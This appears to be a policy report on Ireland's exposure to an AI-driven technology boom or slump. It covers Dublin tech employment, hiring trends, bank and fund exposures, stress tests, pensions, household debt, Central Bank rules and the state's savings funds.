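A technology slump would hurt Dublin most. Foreign-owned companies supported by the agencies provide 138,928 permanent full-time jobs there, two thirds more than in 2016. Technology companies were among the biggest tenants of the offices built in those years. When they stopped growing in 2022, some had more space than they needed, and Meta tried to sublet part of its new campus in Ballsbridge. Remote working emptied offices too, so it's hard to say how much of the surplus came from job cuts.

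Well-paid newcomers push up rents and house prices in a city that has built too few homes. If many of them lost their jobs or left, rents and prices would fall, which would hurt landlords and recent buyers but help people looking for a home. The shortage would limit the fall, because other tenants are waiting.

### The job cuts of 2022 and 2023

Meta announced about 350 Irish redundancies in November 2022 and up to 490 more in 2023. Google cut around 240 Irish jobs that year. Many technology companies said they were cutting jobs because they had hired too many people during the pandemic.

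The department's survey shows how much the cuts changed the totals. All the figures are for permanent full-time jobs.

| Year | Foreign-owned information, communication and computer services | Change on previous year | All foreign-owned companies in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 103,243 | +10,207 | 276,081 |
| 2022 | 113,240 | +9,997 | 297,241 |
| 2023 | 109,810 | −3,430 | 299,042 |
| 2024 | 109,043 | −767 | 302,831 |
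| 2025 | 109,300 | +257 | 306,679 |

The 3% fall in 2023 reversed only about a third of the previous year's growth. Foreign-owned companies as a whole kept adding jobs, because manufacturers and financial firms were still expanding.

The end of job growth did more lasting damage than the redundancies. Between 2016 and 2019, before the pandemic, foreign-owned technology services firms added about 6,500 jobs a year. At that pace they would have had nearly 128,000 jobs in 2025, about 18,000 more than they did, a shortfall that redundancy announcements don't include.

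The survey counts jobs and doesn't track workers, so it can't show how quickly people found new jobs. Unemployment has been at 5% or below since 2021, according to The Irish Times' *Irish unemployment remains near historic low of 4.8%* (2026). This is only weak evidence that most people found work quickly, because the 3,430 jobs lost in 2023 amount to about 0.1% of the labour force, and the national rate would have barely moved even if nobody had found another job. Some of the workers had come from abroad and may have left Ireland.

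More encouragingly, foreign-owned technology services lost 5,962 jobs in 2025 but gained 6,219, so some employers were hiring even though the sector's total hardly changed.

### If AI disappoints

An AI slump could be harder on workers than the 2023 downturn, because AI companies, chipmakers and cloud providers buy from one another and might all stop hiring at once.

If foreign-owned technology services lost 10% of their jobs, about 11,000 people would be out of work, more than twice the fall in jobs between 2022 and 2024. If none of them found new work, the state would lose about €370 million a year in income tax, roughly 1% of income tax revenue. If suppliers and shops lost another 9,000 jobs, in line with IDA Ireland's rule of thumb, the combined losses would raise the unemployment rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The rate was 4.7% in November, according to The Irish Times' *Irish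 unemployment rate unchanged at 4.7%* (2026).

The people affected would cut their spending sharply. A single worker on €100,000 takes home about €1,240 a week. Ireland's pay-related unemployment benefit pays at most €450 a week for the first three months, and less after that. Redundancy payments would replace some of the lost income for many, especially at the largest companies, which tend to pay more than the legal minimum.

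Even so, this would be far milder than the property crash. Construction employed more than a tenth of Irish workers in 2007, and more than half of those jobs disappeared in the years after. Unemployment reached about 15%. Technology is a smaller employer, and its customers are mostly abroad, so a fall in Irish spending would not reduce its sales as it did for builders. A worldwide recession would do more harm than the example suggests, because multinationals in other industries would shrink too.

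### If AI succeeds quickly

AI can reduce a software company's sales even when customers like its product. Suppose a company charges €500 a year for each person who uses its customer service program. A client with 1,000 support staff pays €500,000 a year. If AI lets the client manage with 400, the bill falls to €200,000. The software company can try to charge for each completed task instead, but by then a rival may have used AI to write a cheaper program.

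The companies that profit from AI might also need fewer people in Ireland. European headquarters in Dublin employ many people in sales, customer support and content moderation, in dozens of languages. AI is already good at much of this work, so Microsoft or Google could have a record year on the stock market while cutting staff in Ireland.

They would not guarantee Irish tax revenue either. Suppose an Irish subsidiary replaces an unmarried employee earning €100,000 with an AI service that costs €20,000 a year. At current rates, the state loses about €47,000 a year in income tax, universal social charge and social insurance, including the employer's contribution. The subsidiary saves about €91,000 a year and pays almost €14,000 more in corporation tax, at 15% of the saving. The state is €33,000 a year worse off until the employee finds a similar job. It would lose more if the saving ended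 up as profit in another country.

The outlook for jobs is better if AI brings in new business. If each programmer gets 25% more done, an employer can produce the same software with 20% fewer programmers. But if lower costs let it sell more than 25% more software, it has to hire. Nobody knows yet which effect will be larger, and the answer may differ between, say, cloud computing and customer support.

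### What has happened to hiring so far

Irish technology employment has weakened while the wider economy has kept adding jobs. Information and communication lost more jobs than any other sector in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the Central Statistics Office's *Labour Force Survey Quarter 4 2025*. Industry added 22,000 jobs over the same period and education 18,500. Information and communication again had the largest fall in the first quarter of 2026, according to RTÉ's *Increase in unemployment amid drop in tech jobs* (2026). Total employment still grew by 21,000 in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Waterford News & Star's *Number of people employed increased by 21,000 in Q2 2026*.

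Job advertisements suggest that employers want different skills as well as fewer people. *AI hiring demand rises as tech jobs market cools* (Kitson, 2026) reports figures from the consultancy Accenture for the first half of 2026. Demand for AI skills rose by 10.6%, from a base of about 18,000 advertisements, but total demand across the six technology categories fell by 7.2%, with declines in all five others. Some of the apparent growth in AI work may be relabelling, because an employer can add "AI" to the advertisement for an ordinary programming job.

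The most worrying figure for new graduates is a 16% drop in entry-level hiring in "AI-augmented" sectors, from the Labour Market Pulse survey reported in The Irish Times' *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026). This doesn't prove that AI caused the drop, because technology companies, which use a lot of AI, also hired too many people during the pandemic. A better test would compare junior and senior hiring at the same companies.

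In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare jobs with different levels of exposure to AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, after they allowed for changes that affected whole companies. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys of 25,000 workers with official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Both studies looked at much weaker AI than companies could buy in late 2026, so the Danish result is only limited evidence about the effects of newer AI.

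The Irish evidence on age is also mixed. In October 2026 youth unemployment was 11.5%, more than double the overall rate. The Irish Times' *Why do so many under-35s struggle to find work* (2026) put the number of unemployed people under 35 at over 80,000 in the second quarter, which was more than half of all the unemployed. Some of them said that shops and restaurants had turned them down for being overqualified. But young people have higher unemployment in almost every country, with or without AI. Ireland's youth employment rate barely changed in the year to the end of 2025, from 46.1% to 46.0%, though it includes many students with part-time jobs and so could hide a problem among graduates.

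Older workers may be no safer than young ones. Speakers at a December conference said the data suggested that both groups had been hit about equally, according to The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026). Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound, the EU's research agency for working conditions, saw changes in hiring patterns in the sectors that had used AI most effectively.

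Programmers are a useful test because AI writes code well. The department's survey found almost no change in their numbers in 2025. Foreign-owned computer programming companies added 152 permanent full-time jobs, and Irish-owned ones lost 200. The Irish-owned companies shrank by 8%, but they are a small part of the total. AI improved a lot in 2026, so the next survey will be a better test.

The timing of the slowdown also suggests that AI was not the main cause at first. Foreign-owned technology services lost the most jobs in 2023, when AI could do far less than it can now and interest rates were rising quickly. AI is a more plausible cause of the weakness in 2026, although interest rates were rising again.

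Estimates of how many jobs are at risk differ mainly because they measure different things. *Artificial Intelligence: Friend or Foe?*, a 2024 paper by the Department of Finance and the Department of Enterprise, estimated that about 63% of Irish workers were in occupations exposed to AI. It sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and by whether AI was more likely to help workers or replace them. Roughly half of the exposed workers were in occupations where AI was more likely to replace them. A later study, reported in The Irish Times' *Clerical and high-tech workers most at risk from AI growth, study finds* (2026), put the number of jobs vulnerable to automation at about 110,000, or 4% of the total, with clerical and high-tech workers most at risk. Neither number is a forecast of redundancies, because an employer may keep someone whose tasks have changed.

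### From lost jobs to bad loans

Banks and funds that have never lent to an AI company can still lose money if AI damages their borrowers. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), a special feature of the ECB's November review, examined how AI could affect lenders. One danger is lenders' exposure to companies whose business AI is changing, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A sizeable share of companies faced AI-related risks and opportunities, mostly in information technology and finance, according to a new indicator.

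Those two industries are unusually important in Ireland. Foreign-owned technology and financial services companies together had about 145,000 permanent full-time jobs in 2025, or 47% of all such jobs at the foreign-owned companies in the department's survey. The ECB's indicator includes companies that could benefit from AI, so the 145,000 figure is not a count of threatened jobs.

In a hypothetical example, a software company earns €10 million a year before interest and has borrowed €50 million at 8%, so it pays €4 million a year in interest. If an AI rival halves its earnings to €5 million, it can still pay the interest, and the loan looks sound. But when the loan falls due, a new lender willing to lend five times earnings will offer only €25 million, and the company can't repay the rest. Its main asset is software that the AI rival has made less valuable, so the original lender can't recover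 much by selling it.

Private credit funds have made many loans to software companies. In May, Makhlouf expressed concern about private credit for both software and AI companies and called these markets "opaque", as Holmes reported. A fund that lent to both kinds of company may be less diversified than it looks, because the AI companies may default if AI disappoints and the software companies may default if it succeeds quickly.

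Workers who lose their jobs could also fall behind on their loans. Under the Central Bank's mortgage rules, two technology workers who each earn €80,000 can usually borrow up to €640,000 together for a first home. At 4% interest over 30 years, they would repay about €3,055 a month, a third of their combined take-home pay. If one of them lost their job, repayments would take more than 60% of the other's take-home pay.

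The bank would still lose little if the couple could sell the house for more than they owed. If they had borrowed 90% of its price, a sale would cover the loan as long as the price had fallen by no more than about 10%, before costs. Widespread redundancies in Dublin could make people miss payments and push down house prices at the same time, which would be worse for banks than either alone. Some people who lost their jobs would have savings or find other work before they fell behind.

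### The case for more jobs

Ireland might also gain jobs from AI if investment continues, as the ESRI expects. Ireland was creating AI jobs at up to three times the pace of neighbouring countries, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland creating AI jobs at up to three times pace* (2026). The skills report behind that figure also warned of a two-speed economy, because large companies were adopting AI faster than small ones.

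Foreign companies are still investing in Ireland. In the first half of 2026, IDA Ireland (2026) secured 190 investments with commitments to create 10,410 jobs, compared with 15,319 expected jobs in all of 2025. Fifty-four of the investors were new to Ireland. These jobs cover all industries, and companies usually fill them over several years. In 2025, employment at IDA Ireland's client companies rose by only 4,726, because some cut jobs while others added them.

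Higher productivity could help Irish workers even if technology companies employ fewer people. If AI lets an Irish insurer or food company do more with the same staff, it can pay higher wages or win customers abroad. But Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that a study of euro area companies found no statistically significant difference in productivity overall between AI users and other companies. In technology sectors, though, companies that used AI were more likely to report higher productivity. The study found no evidence that adopting AI had led to job losses.

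Data centres may account for much of the AI investment, and they create few permanent jobs for their cost. Builders and electricians work on them for a few years, then a small staff runs them. Ireland would gain more lasting employment if multinationals also developed and sold AI products from their Irish offices. It has some advantage in attracting experienced specialists to do this, since the Labour Market Pulse ranked it fourth in the world for net migration of AI talent. The same report also recorded the drop in entry-level hiring, which made it harder for Irish graduates to get a first job.

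## Could Irish banks, funds and households absorb a market fall?

Irish banks could probably absorb a steep fall in AI shares. The banks own very few of these shares, and regulators have tested them against a much deeper recession than such a fall seems likely to cause. Funds based in Ireland own a lot of US shares, but most of their investors live abroad. Irish households would be hurt mainly through their pensions and, if the fall led to a slump, through job losses.

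### What the banks own and whom they lend to

The three domestic retail banks, AIB, Bank of Ireland and Permanent TSB, use customer deposits mainly for mortgages, business loans and government bonds. In slides from May 2026, the Central Bank of Ireland said the country's financial sector had limited direct exposure to AI-related market shocks.

When a bank loses money, the loss comes out of its capital, which belongs to its shareholders. Regulators measure capital as a percentage of the bank's loans and other assets, after weighting them by risk. At the end of 2024 the ratio was 15.1% at AIB and 14.6% at Bank of Ireland. The Central Bank of Ireland calculated in November 2025 that new EU rules had since raised the domestic banks' ratios by about 1.2 percentage points. The increase came from a change in how the banks weight risk, so it didn't give them more capital to cover losses.

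Most borrowers are repaying on time. In mid-2025, only 1.9% of the domestic banks' loans were non-performing, which roughly means the borrower was more than 90 days behind or unlikely to repay in full. After the property crash, the figure was above 25%. Business loans looked weaker than mortgages. Banks had marked 23.4% of business loans as much riskier than when they were made, although those borrowers were still paying.

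Multinationals in Ireland borrow very little from Irish banks because they get most of their money from their parent companies. If Google's Irish business shrank, AIB would be unlikely to lose money on a loan to it. But Google's staff could fall behind on their mortgages, and its caterers and landlords could fall behind on their business loans. The Central Bank expected a trade shock to reach the banks partly through people who work in exposed industries, and an AI slump could reach the banks the same way.

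Suppose 20,000 people lose their jobs in a technology slump, and half of them owe €300,000 each on a mortgage, or €3 billion in total. If a quarter of these borrowers never resume their payments, and the lenders recover 80% of the debt by selling the homes, the lenders lose €150 million. By comparison, AIB alone made a profit of €2.35 billion in 2024.

Offices could cause bigger losses. In June 2025, 13% of the domestic banks' commercial property loans were in arrears, on eased terms or non-performing, compared with 5–6% of their other business loans. A technology slump would reduce rents and property values in Dublin, where many offices are already empty.

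Close to half of the banks' business lending goes to companies outside Ireland, and the Central Bank considers these loans significant compared with the banks' capital. An American recession could therefore cause the banks losses even if Irish workers kept their jobs.

### The stress tests

The European Banking Authority tests large banks every two years. Its 2025 test assumed a severe recession and a breakdown in trade, in which EU output fell by 6.3% over three years and Irish unemployment reached 11.7%. The Irish banks' capital ratio fell by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.7 points for EU banks overall, and stayed well above the legal minimum. The ECB applied the same scenario to 96 euro area banks, including smaller ones, and their average ratio fell by 4 points to 12%.

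Central Bank researchers used the EBA scenario to test borrowers too. They defined a household as stretched if it spent more than 70% of its take-home pay on debt repayments and basic living costs.

| Group | Measure | Before the shock | After the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households with mortgages | Share of mortgage debt owed by stretched households | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | Share short of cash | 5% | 10–15% |
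| Small and medium-sized companies | Median profit margin | 23% | Below 13% |

Stretched households had owed 15.7% of mortgage debt in 2013, when the damage from the property crash was near its worst.

The EBA test assumed much higher unemployment than a typical technology slump would cause. A slump that eliminated 20,000 jobs would leave unemployment at about 5.4%, less than half the rate in the test's scenario.

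But the test may make Irish banks look safer than they would be after an AI crash. It assumed fairly high interest rates, and the extra interest income helped to cover their losses. After a crash, the ECB might cut rates. A bank with €30 billion on deposit at the central bank would then earn €300 million less a year for each percentage point cut.

The EBA scenario also hit manufacturing, finance and retail hardest in Ireland, while an AI slump would start with technology. The household results came mostly from falling incomes, with few people losing their jobs for long. A programmer who loses a €100,000 salary is in much more trouble than ten people on that salary who each lose a tenth of it, even though the total loss is the same.

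The ECB designed a different kind of test for 2026, asking each bank to describe a geopolitical shock that would cut its capital ratio by at least 3 percentage points. This can reveal dangers that regulators haven't thought of, but the banks' answers are hard to compare because each bank chooses its own scenario.

### Ireland's very large fund industry

Funds based in Ireland hold roughly €5 trillion in assets, about 15 times the country's annual national income. International fund managers set up funds there because they can sell them across the EU and because Ireland has many accountants, lawyers and administrators who specialise in funds. Ireland is also Europe's main base for exchange-traded funds, which usually track an index and trade like shares.

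Share funds account for around two fifths of the total. If they invest like a typical world index fund, which puts more than 60% of its money in American companies, they own about €1.2 trillion of US shares. This estimate is rough because some funds invest in a single country or industry.

A 30% fall in US shares would cost these funds €360 billion, more than Ireland's annual national income. But the funds hold this money for their investors, rather than owning it as a bank owns its capital. Most of the investors are abroad, so a pension saver in Germany or Italy might bear the loss on a fund legally based in Dublin.

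Ireland would lose some fee income, because administrators often charge a small percentage of a fund's value. Their revenue falls when share prices fall, even though their workload stays the same. A long slump could lead to job cuts at these firms.

### How funds can deepen a fall

A fund may have to sell shares after a market fall because investors want their money back. Suppose a €10 billion fund keeps €100 million in cash and the rest in shares, and share prices drop by 20%. The fund is now worth about €8 billion. If investors withdraw 5% of that, it has to pay out about €400 million. Even after using all its cash, it has to sell about €300 million of shares at the lower prices.

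A fund that has borrowed may have to sell shares even if no investor withdraws money. Suppose it owns €100 million of shares and owes €50 million, and its lender won't let the debt exceed half of the fund's assets. If the shares fall 20%, to €80 million, the fund has to sell a quarter of them and use the €20 million to repay debt. It then has €60 million of shares and €30 million of debt.

Irish funds alone could not push American share prices down much in this way. If investors withdrew 5% of €1.2 trillion, the funds would sell €60 billion of shares in a market worth tens of trillions. The danger is that funds around the world own the same shares and could all sell them at the same time. Forced selling also does more damage in smaller markets, such as those for corporate bonds, where sellers can go days without finding a buyer.

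The ECB concluded in its November 2026 review that non-banks were more vulnerable than banks. It warned that non-banks could lose money on many assets at once, and that withdrawals and borrowing could leave some funds short of cash. It thought a fall in AI assets would do euro area banks little direct harm, but they could suffer through their links with non-banks. For example, funds lend to banks, and a fund that needs cash may stop lending. Irish retail banks depend less on this lending than many other banks do, because they get most of their funding from ordinary depositors.

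European investors can also lose money on the dollar. Earlier in 2026, the ECB said that non-banks with concentrated American holdings were exposed to both falling prices and exchange-rate changes. If US shares fall by 20% and the dollar falls by 10% against the euro, a European investor loses 28%. In several past crises the dollar rose, which reduced these losses, but in April 2025 it fell along with shares.

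That month also tested the funds. The S&P 500 lost about 12% in four trading days after the United States announced new tariffs. Some Irish-based funds needed more cash, but markets kept working, according to the Irish Examiner's *Global trade and geopolitical tensions to hurt domestic demand* (2025). Because of the turbulence, the Central Bank of Ireland's *Financial Stability Review 2025 I* (2025) included an extra assessment of funds and other non-banks that mainly serve foreign clients. The episode is encouraging but limited evidence, since share prices recovered within weeks. In a fall like that of 2000–2002, funds could face withdrawals for years.

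### Insurers and non-bank lenders

In mid-2025, Irish insurers had 179% of the capital that regulators required, and almost every firm had at least 128%. They bore the risk on €121 billion of investments, about half of which was in bonds and other fixed-interest assets.

Life insurers held another €320 billion, mostly to back policies whose value rises and falls with the investments. If those investments lost 20%, policyholders would lose €64 billion. The insurers would lose only fees, about €320 million a year if they charged 0.5% of assets. Many policyholders live abroad. Across the whole insurance industry, 72% of premiums in 2024 related to risks outside Ireland.

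Irish savers have also put very little into Irish-based private credit funds. These funds grew from €18 billion in 2019 to €70 billion in 2024, but Irish households and businesses owned less than €0.5 billion of them, and Irish banks, insurers and pension funds owned about €0.2 billion. Most of the funds don't let investors withdraw whenever they like, so a sudden wave of withdrawals is unlikely.

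A market fall could do more harm through non-bank lenders to Irish businesses. They made 36.5% of new loans to small and medium-sized companies in 2024, and 55.5% of new loans to such companies in property. Research cited by the Central Bank suggests that they cut lending more than banks do when international financial conditions worsen. A builder in Galway might therefore struggle to borrow after a crash in New York, even if Irish banks were sound. Banks could take on some of these customers, but might turn down companies that borrow only from non-banks, because they tend to have more debt and less cash.

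### Pension savers

Many Irish people own AI shares through their pensions. In late 2025, a typical world index fund had around a fifth of its money in Big Tech.

A market fall would hurt workers near retirement more than younger ones. Someone about to retire with €300,000 in a pension, 60% of it in shares, would lose €54,000 if share prices fell 30%. That is more than three years of withdrawals at €15,000 a year. A 30-year-old has decades to recover and can buy more shares while they are cheap. Workers with a defined-benefit pension, which promises an income based on salary and years of service, have some protection because the employer is supposed to cover a shortfall.

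The state's automatic enrolment scheme, My Future Fund, started in January 2026. It enrols employees between 23 and 60 who earn more than €20,000 a year and don't already pay into a pension through their job. For the first three years, the worker and the employer each contribute 1.5% of pay, and the state adds 0.5%. The default plan invests more in shares for younger workers and gradually moves their savings into safer assets as they approach retirement.

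These savers have very little invested so far. A worker on €40,000 pays in €600 in the first year, the employer adds €600, and the state adds €200. If that €1,400 fell by 30%, €980 would remain, which is more than the worker paid in. A fall in 2036 would matter more, because the accounts will be larger and total contributions are due to reach 14% of pay. An early crash could still do lasting damage if it scared people into leaving the scheme.

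### Household debts and savings

Most Irish households own few shares outside their pensions, and surveys suggest that only about one in ten owns any directly. The Irish Examiner reported in 2025 that households invested relatively little in financial assets, which limits how much a fall in share prices would reduce their wealth. Most of that wealth is in housing. Households also have more than €160 billion in bank deposits, which don't lose value when shares fall.

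Irish households owe much less than before the last crisis. Their debt fell from 225% of disposable income in 2009 to 93% in early 2025. The typical borrower spent 14% of take-home pay on debt repayments in 2023. The share of mortgage accounts more than 90 days behind was 3.5% in mid-2025, half the level of early 2021.

Some people have much less room to cope than these averages suggest. Makhlouf did not name the more vulnerable groups in the November 2026 statement carried by The Dublin Channel. The Central Bank's 2025 review identified lower-income borrowers as more vulnerable, who tend to have smaller savings and less spending they can cut. About 15% of them spent more than 35% of their take-home pay on debt.

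Rising interest rates will also hurt some mortgage holders. According to the Central Bank's slides from May, many borrowers' fixed rates will expire within three years. If someone with €300,000 left to repay over 25 years moves from a 3% rate to 4%, the monthly payment rises by about €160.

The 2025 review also found that employees in technology and finance were more likely to have heavy debt repayments than those in manufacturing. But fewer than one in ten had repayments above 35% of take-home pay, so most would have some room to cut spending if their income fell.

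### What the Central Bank's rules can do

The Central Bank can't prevent a fall in US share prices, but it can prepare lenders and funds for one. Its main tool for banks is the countercyclical capital buffer. In July the Central Bank of Ireland (2026) kept the buffer at 1.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets in Ireland, although it noticed some signs of slower growth. It considers that level right when risks from the economic cycle are neither high nor low.

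A hypothetical bank has €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of Irish loans, all of which count in full towards its capital requirement. The requirement is 12%, including the 1.5% buffer, so the bank has exactly enough capital. It then loses €1.5 billion on bad loans, which leaves it with €10.5 billion of capital and €98.5 billion of loans. At 12%, that capital supports only €87.5 billion of loans. To meet the requirement again, the bank would have to raise money from investors or reduce its loans by another €11 billion.

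If the Central Bank cut the buffer to zero, the required ratio would fall to 10.5%. The same €10.5 billion would then support €100 billion of lending, and the bank would not have to shrink. The Central Bank cut the buffer from 1% to zero in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. But a lower requirement doesn't force a bank to lend, and a cautious bank may keep the spare capital. The buffer also doesn't help businesses that borrow from non-bank lenders.

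The mortgage limits reduce the number of borrowers who get into trouble. First-time buyers can usually borrow up to four times their gross income, and other home buyers up to 3.5 times. Both can borrow up to 90% of the price of the home, while landlords can borrow up to 70%. Lenders can exceed these limits for up to 15% of new lending to home buyers. In the mid-2000s, a tenth of borrowers borrowed more than 5.5 times their income. Someone earning €80,000 who borrowed 5.5 times their income would repay about €2,100 a month over 30 years at 4% interest, compared with €1,530 if they borrowed four times.

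These limits have worked for years, so they offer some protection against a crash in 2027. Tightening them after a crash would not help people who already had a mortgage and would make it harder for others to buy a home.

The Central Bank limits the debt of funds that invest mainly in Irish property to 60% of their assets, and the limit applies to older funds from November 2027. Funds due to comply had average debt of 46.3% of assets in 2024. A fund at that average can lose almost 23% of its assets' value before it reaches the limit, so it is less likely to have to sell offices in a hurry. These funds matter to the market because they were the sellers in 65% of Irish commercial property deals by value in 2024.

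Another rule covers Irish-based funds that use borrowed money to invest in UK government bonds, mostly for British pension schemes. In September 2022 the prices of these bonds fell sharply. The funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further until the Bank of England began buying them.

The funds must now be able to survive a 3 percentage point rise in yields. If yields rise from 5% to 8%, a £100 investment in a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years falls to about £57. A fund that owned only such bonds would need at least £43 of its own money for every £100 invested. As of September 2025, no fund had reported falling short.

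This rule would matter if AI shares and government bonds fell together, for example because inflation kept rising. It would probably not matter in an ordinary share crash, because investors often buy government bonds when they sell shares, which lowers yields.

The ECB also wants countries to keep their capital buffers and borrowing limits but leave room to adjust them, according to EconoTimes' *ECB’s Vujčić Warns as AI Valuations and Fiscal Imbalances Cloud Outlook* (2026). Rules for funds are less developed. EU law restricts how much most funds for ordinary savers can borrow or invest in a single company, but the Central Bank has no special buffer for the Irish-based funds that own US shares.

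The Central Bank has been working on wider rules for funds, and in 2025 it was studying the risks from hedge funds. It also supports methods that make departing investors pay the costs they cause. If a fund loses 1% on the shares it sells to repay an investor, it can give that investor €99 for each €100 withdrawn, so that the remaining investors don't bear the cost. This gives investors less reason to withdraw before others do, although those who expect prices to fall by 30% will still accept a 1% loss to leave.

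## Has the Irish state saved enough to withstand a loss of this revenue?

The state could absorb a slump at technology companies for a few years, but it hasn't saved nearly enough to replace the whole windfall. Its two savings funds should hold about €23 billion at the end of 2026, a little more than one year of windfall corporation tax. Under current law, most of that money can't be withdrawn until 2041.

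### The surplus and the deficit beneath it

The headline budget balance is everything the state collects minus everything it spends. The underlying balance leaves out windfall corporation tax. A state that collects €100 billion, including a €15 billion windfall, and spends €95 billion has a headline surplus of €5 billion and an underlying deficit of €10 billion.

In August the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council projected both balances, using the government's announced plans for Budget 2027. The figures are in billions of euros.

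| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline balance | +9.0 | +8.4 | +6.0 | +1.4 | +5.6 |
| Windfall corporation tax | 20.0 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 26.7 |
| Underlying balance | −11.0 | −12.9 | −17.0 | −20.4 | −21.1 |

Spending rises from 41% of modified national income in 2026 to 42.4% in 2030, while revenue other than the windfall stays just below 38%.

The October budget probably made these figures too optimistic. The council said the budget had put the public finances on a worse path, according to The Irish Times' *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns* (2026). If overspending continued, net spending, which allows for tax changes, would grow by 9% in 2026, rather than the 7% the council had assumed in August. The difference is worth roughly €2.5 billion a year. In November the European Commission predicted that the headline surplus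 would halve by 2028, according to The Irish Times' *State’s budget surplus will halve by 2028 as spending outpaces revenue* (2026).

Forecasts have also been too pessimistic. In October 2025 the Department of Finance expected a 2026 surplus of just over €5 billion and an underlying deficit of almost €14 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Underlying State budget deficit expected to jump to almost €14bn next year* (2025). Ten months later, the council projected a larger surplus and a smaller underlying deficit for the same year.

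### Makhlouf's letter of July 2026

Each summer the governor of the Central Bank writes to the finance minister about the coming budget. In July 2026 Makhlouf warned that the underlying deficit could reach €25.7 billion, or 5.8% of modified national income, by 2030. The main condition is that the government keeps spending more than it budgets for (Central Bank of Ireland, *Governor’s Pre-Budget Letter Published*, 2026).

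In September the bank told a parliamentary committee that the underlying deficit was on course to reach €20 billion by 2030, according to The Irish Times' *Government's underlying budget deficit on course to hit €20bn by 2030* (2026). This figure is close to the council's projection. Continued overspending probably explains most of the gap between the bank's two figures.

The condition is realistic. Excluding the pandemic years, day-to-day spending has exceeded the budget by an average of 2.6% since 2014, which the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council equates to €2.4 billion a year in today's money. Overruns tend to become permanent because the next budget has to pay for the same nurses and teachers. Four more years of €2.4 billion overruns would add €9.6 billion to annual spending by 2030. The bank's two figures differ by €5.7 billion, so the higher one doesn't require larger overruns than usual.

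The state could have almost no surplus even without a crash in AI shares. If the windfall reached €26.7 billion in 2030, as the council projects, the state could run Makhlouf's €25.7 billion underlying deficit and still report a surplus of €1 billion, but it would be spending nearly all of the windfall.

### One fund for a crisis and one for 2041

The state set up both savings funds in July 2024. The National Treasury Management Agency (NTMA) manages them and also borrows on the state's behalf.

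| | Future Ireland Fund | Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Spending from 2041, including the costs of an ageing population | Support in a downturn, and environmental projects in 2026–2030 |
| Regular payments in | 0.8% of GDP a year until 2035 | €2 billion a year until 2030 |
| Withdrawals | None before 2041, then usually up to 3% of the fund a year | Possible since 2026 |
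| Value at end-2025 | €12.7 billion | €4.1 billion |
| Expected value at end-2026 | About €17 billion | About €6 billion |

The funds started with transfers from an older reserve, €4.3 billion to the larger and €2 billion to the smaller, according to the NTMA's *Future Ireland Funds*. The regular payments into them don't depend on the size of the windfall, so if Apple or Microsoft has an unusually good year, the government can spend the extra tax without breaking the funds' rules.

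The government plans to pay an extra €1 billion into the larger fund in 2027, as the Irish Examiner's *Harris set to add further €1bn to Future Ireland Fund* (2026) reported. This would raise that year's payment to €5.8 billion, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Future Ireland Fund to reach 5.8 billion euros in 2027*. With the €2 billion for the smaller fund, the state would save €7.8 billion, or 37% of the windfall projected for 2027. The Dáil, the lower house of parliament, has to approve the extra payment.

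The NTMA's *Future Ireland Fund Investment Strategy* (2025) explains that the Dáil can also reduce or skip a payment into the larger fund if the public finances deteriorate badly. Skipping payments would save the state about €5 billion of cash a year in a crisis, but leave the fund with less for pensions and healthcare later.

### How much is in US technology shares

At the end of 2025, both funds held cash and short-dated bonds, mostly issued by euro area governments such as Germany and France, and owned no shares.

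The larger fund has been buying shares since January 2026. The NTMA planned to have 80% of the fund in shares after about 12 months, and to buy gradually because stock markets had become so concentrated in a few companies. If the fund is worth €17 billion when the buying ends, €13.6 billion will be in shares. If a fifth of that is in Big Tech, as in a typical world index fund, it will hold about €2.7 billion of Big Tech shares.

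The real figure may be higher. The fund tracks a version of a world index designed to fit the Paris climate agreement, and it can't own fossil fuel companies. Such indexes often give more weight to technology companies, which produce relatively little carbon for their size. The NTMA reports the fund's investments once a year, so the next annual report should show how much the fund bought.

If Big Tech shares halved, the fund would lose around €1.4 billion, or 8% of its value. If all its shares fell by 30%, it would lose €4.1 billion. Some of the loss would come just as tax revenue was falling, but the fund has no withdrawals to make before 2041, so it wouldn't have to sell. It could buy more shares at lower prices, as long as the government kept paying in.

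The overlap will grow with the fund, which the government wants to reach €100 billion by 2035, according to The Irish Times' *NTMA picks Amundi, BlackRock, State Street and UBS for new wealth funds* (2026). The NTMA eventually wants 70% of the fund in listed shares. If Big Tech made up a fifth of those shares, the fund would hold €14 billion of it. The NTMA also plans to put 5% into private credit, one of the markets that worry the Central Bank.

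The smaller fund, meant for a crisis, is much better protected. It will keep 90% of its money in low-risk debt and cash and the rest in higher-risk debt, according to the NTMA (2026). An AI crash could reduce the value of the higher-risk debt, but most of the money should be there when the state needs it.

### How long the savings would last

The state could lose anything from one company's tax payments to the whole windfall. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council calculated from Microsoft's accounts that the company paid about €5.6 billion in Irish corporation tax in the year to June 2026, well above the €4 billion implied by its top-up tax. If a slump cut technology groups' Irish profits by a quarter, the state could lose about €6.3 billion a year in corporation tax and other taxes.

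| Loss | Annual cost | Smaller fund alone (€6bn) | Both funds (€23bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Microsoft's corporation tax | €5.6bn | 13 months | 4 years |
| Technology slump | €6.3bn | 11 months | 3 years 8 months |
| All windfall corporation tax | €20bn | Under 4 months | 14 months |

The table assumes that ministers could spend each fund in full as soon as they needed it, and that the funds would keep their value. The last column also depends on a change in the law.

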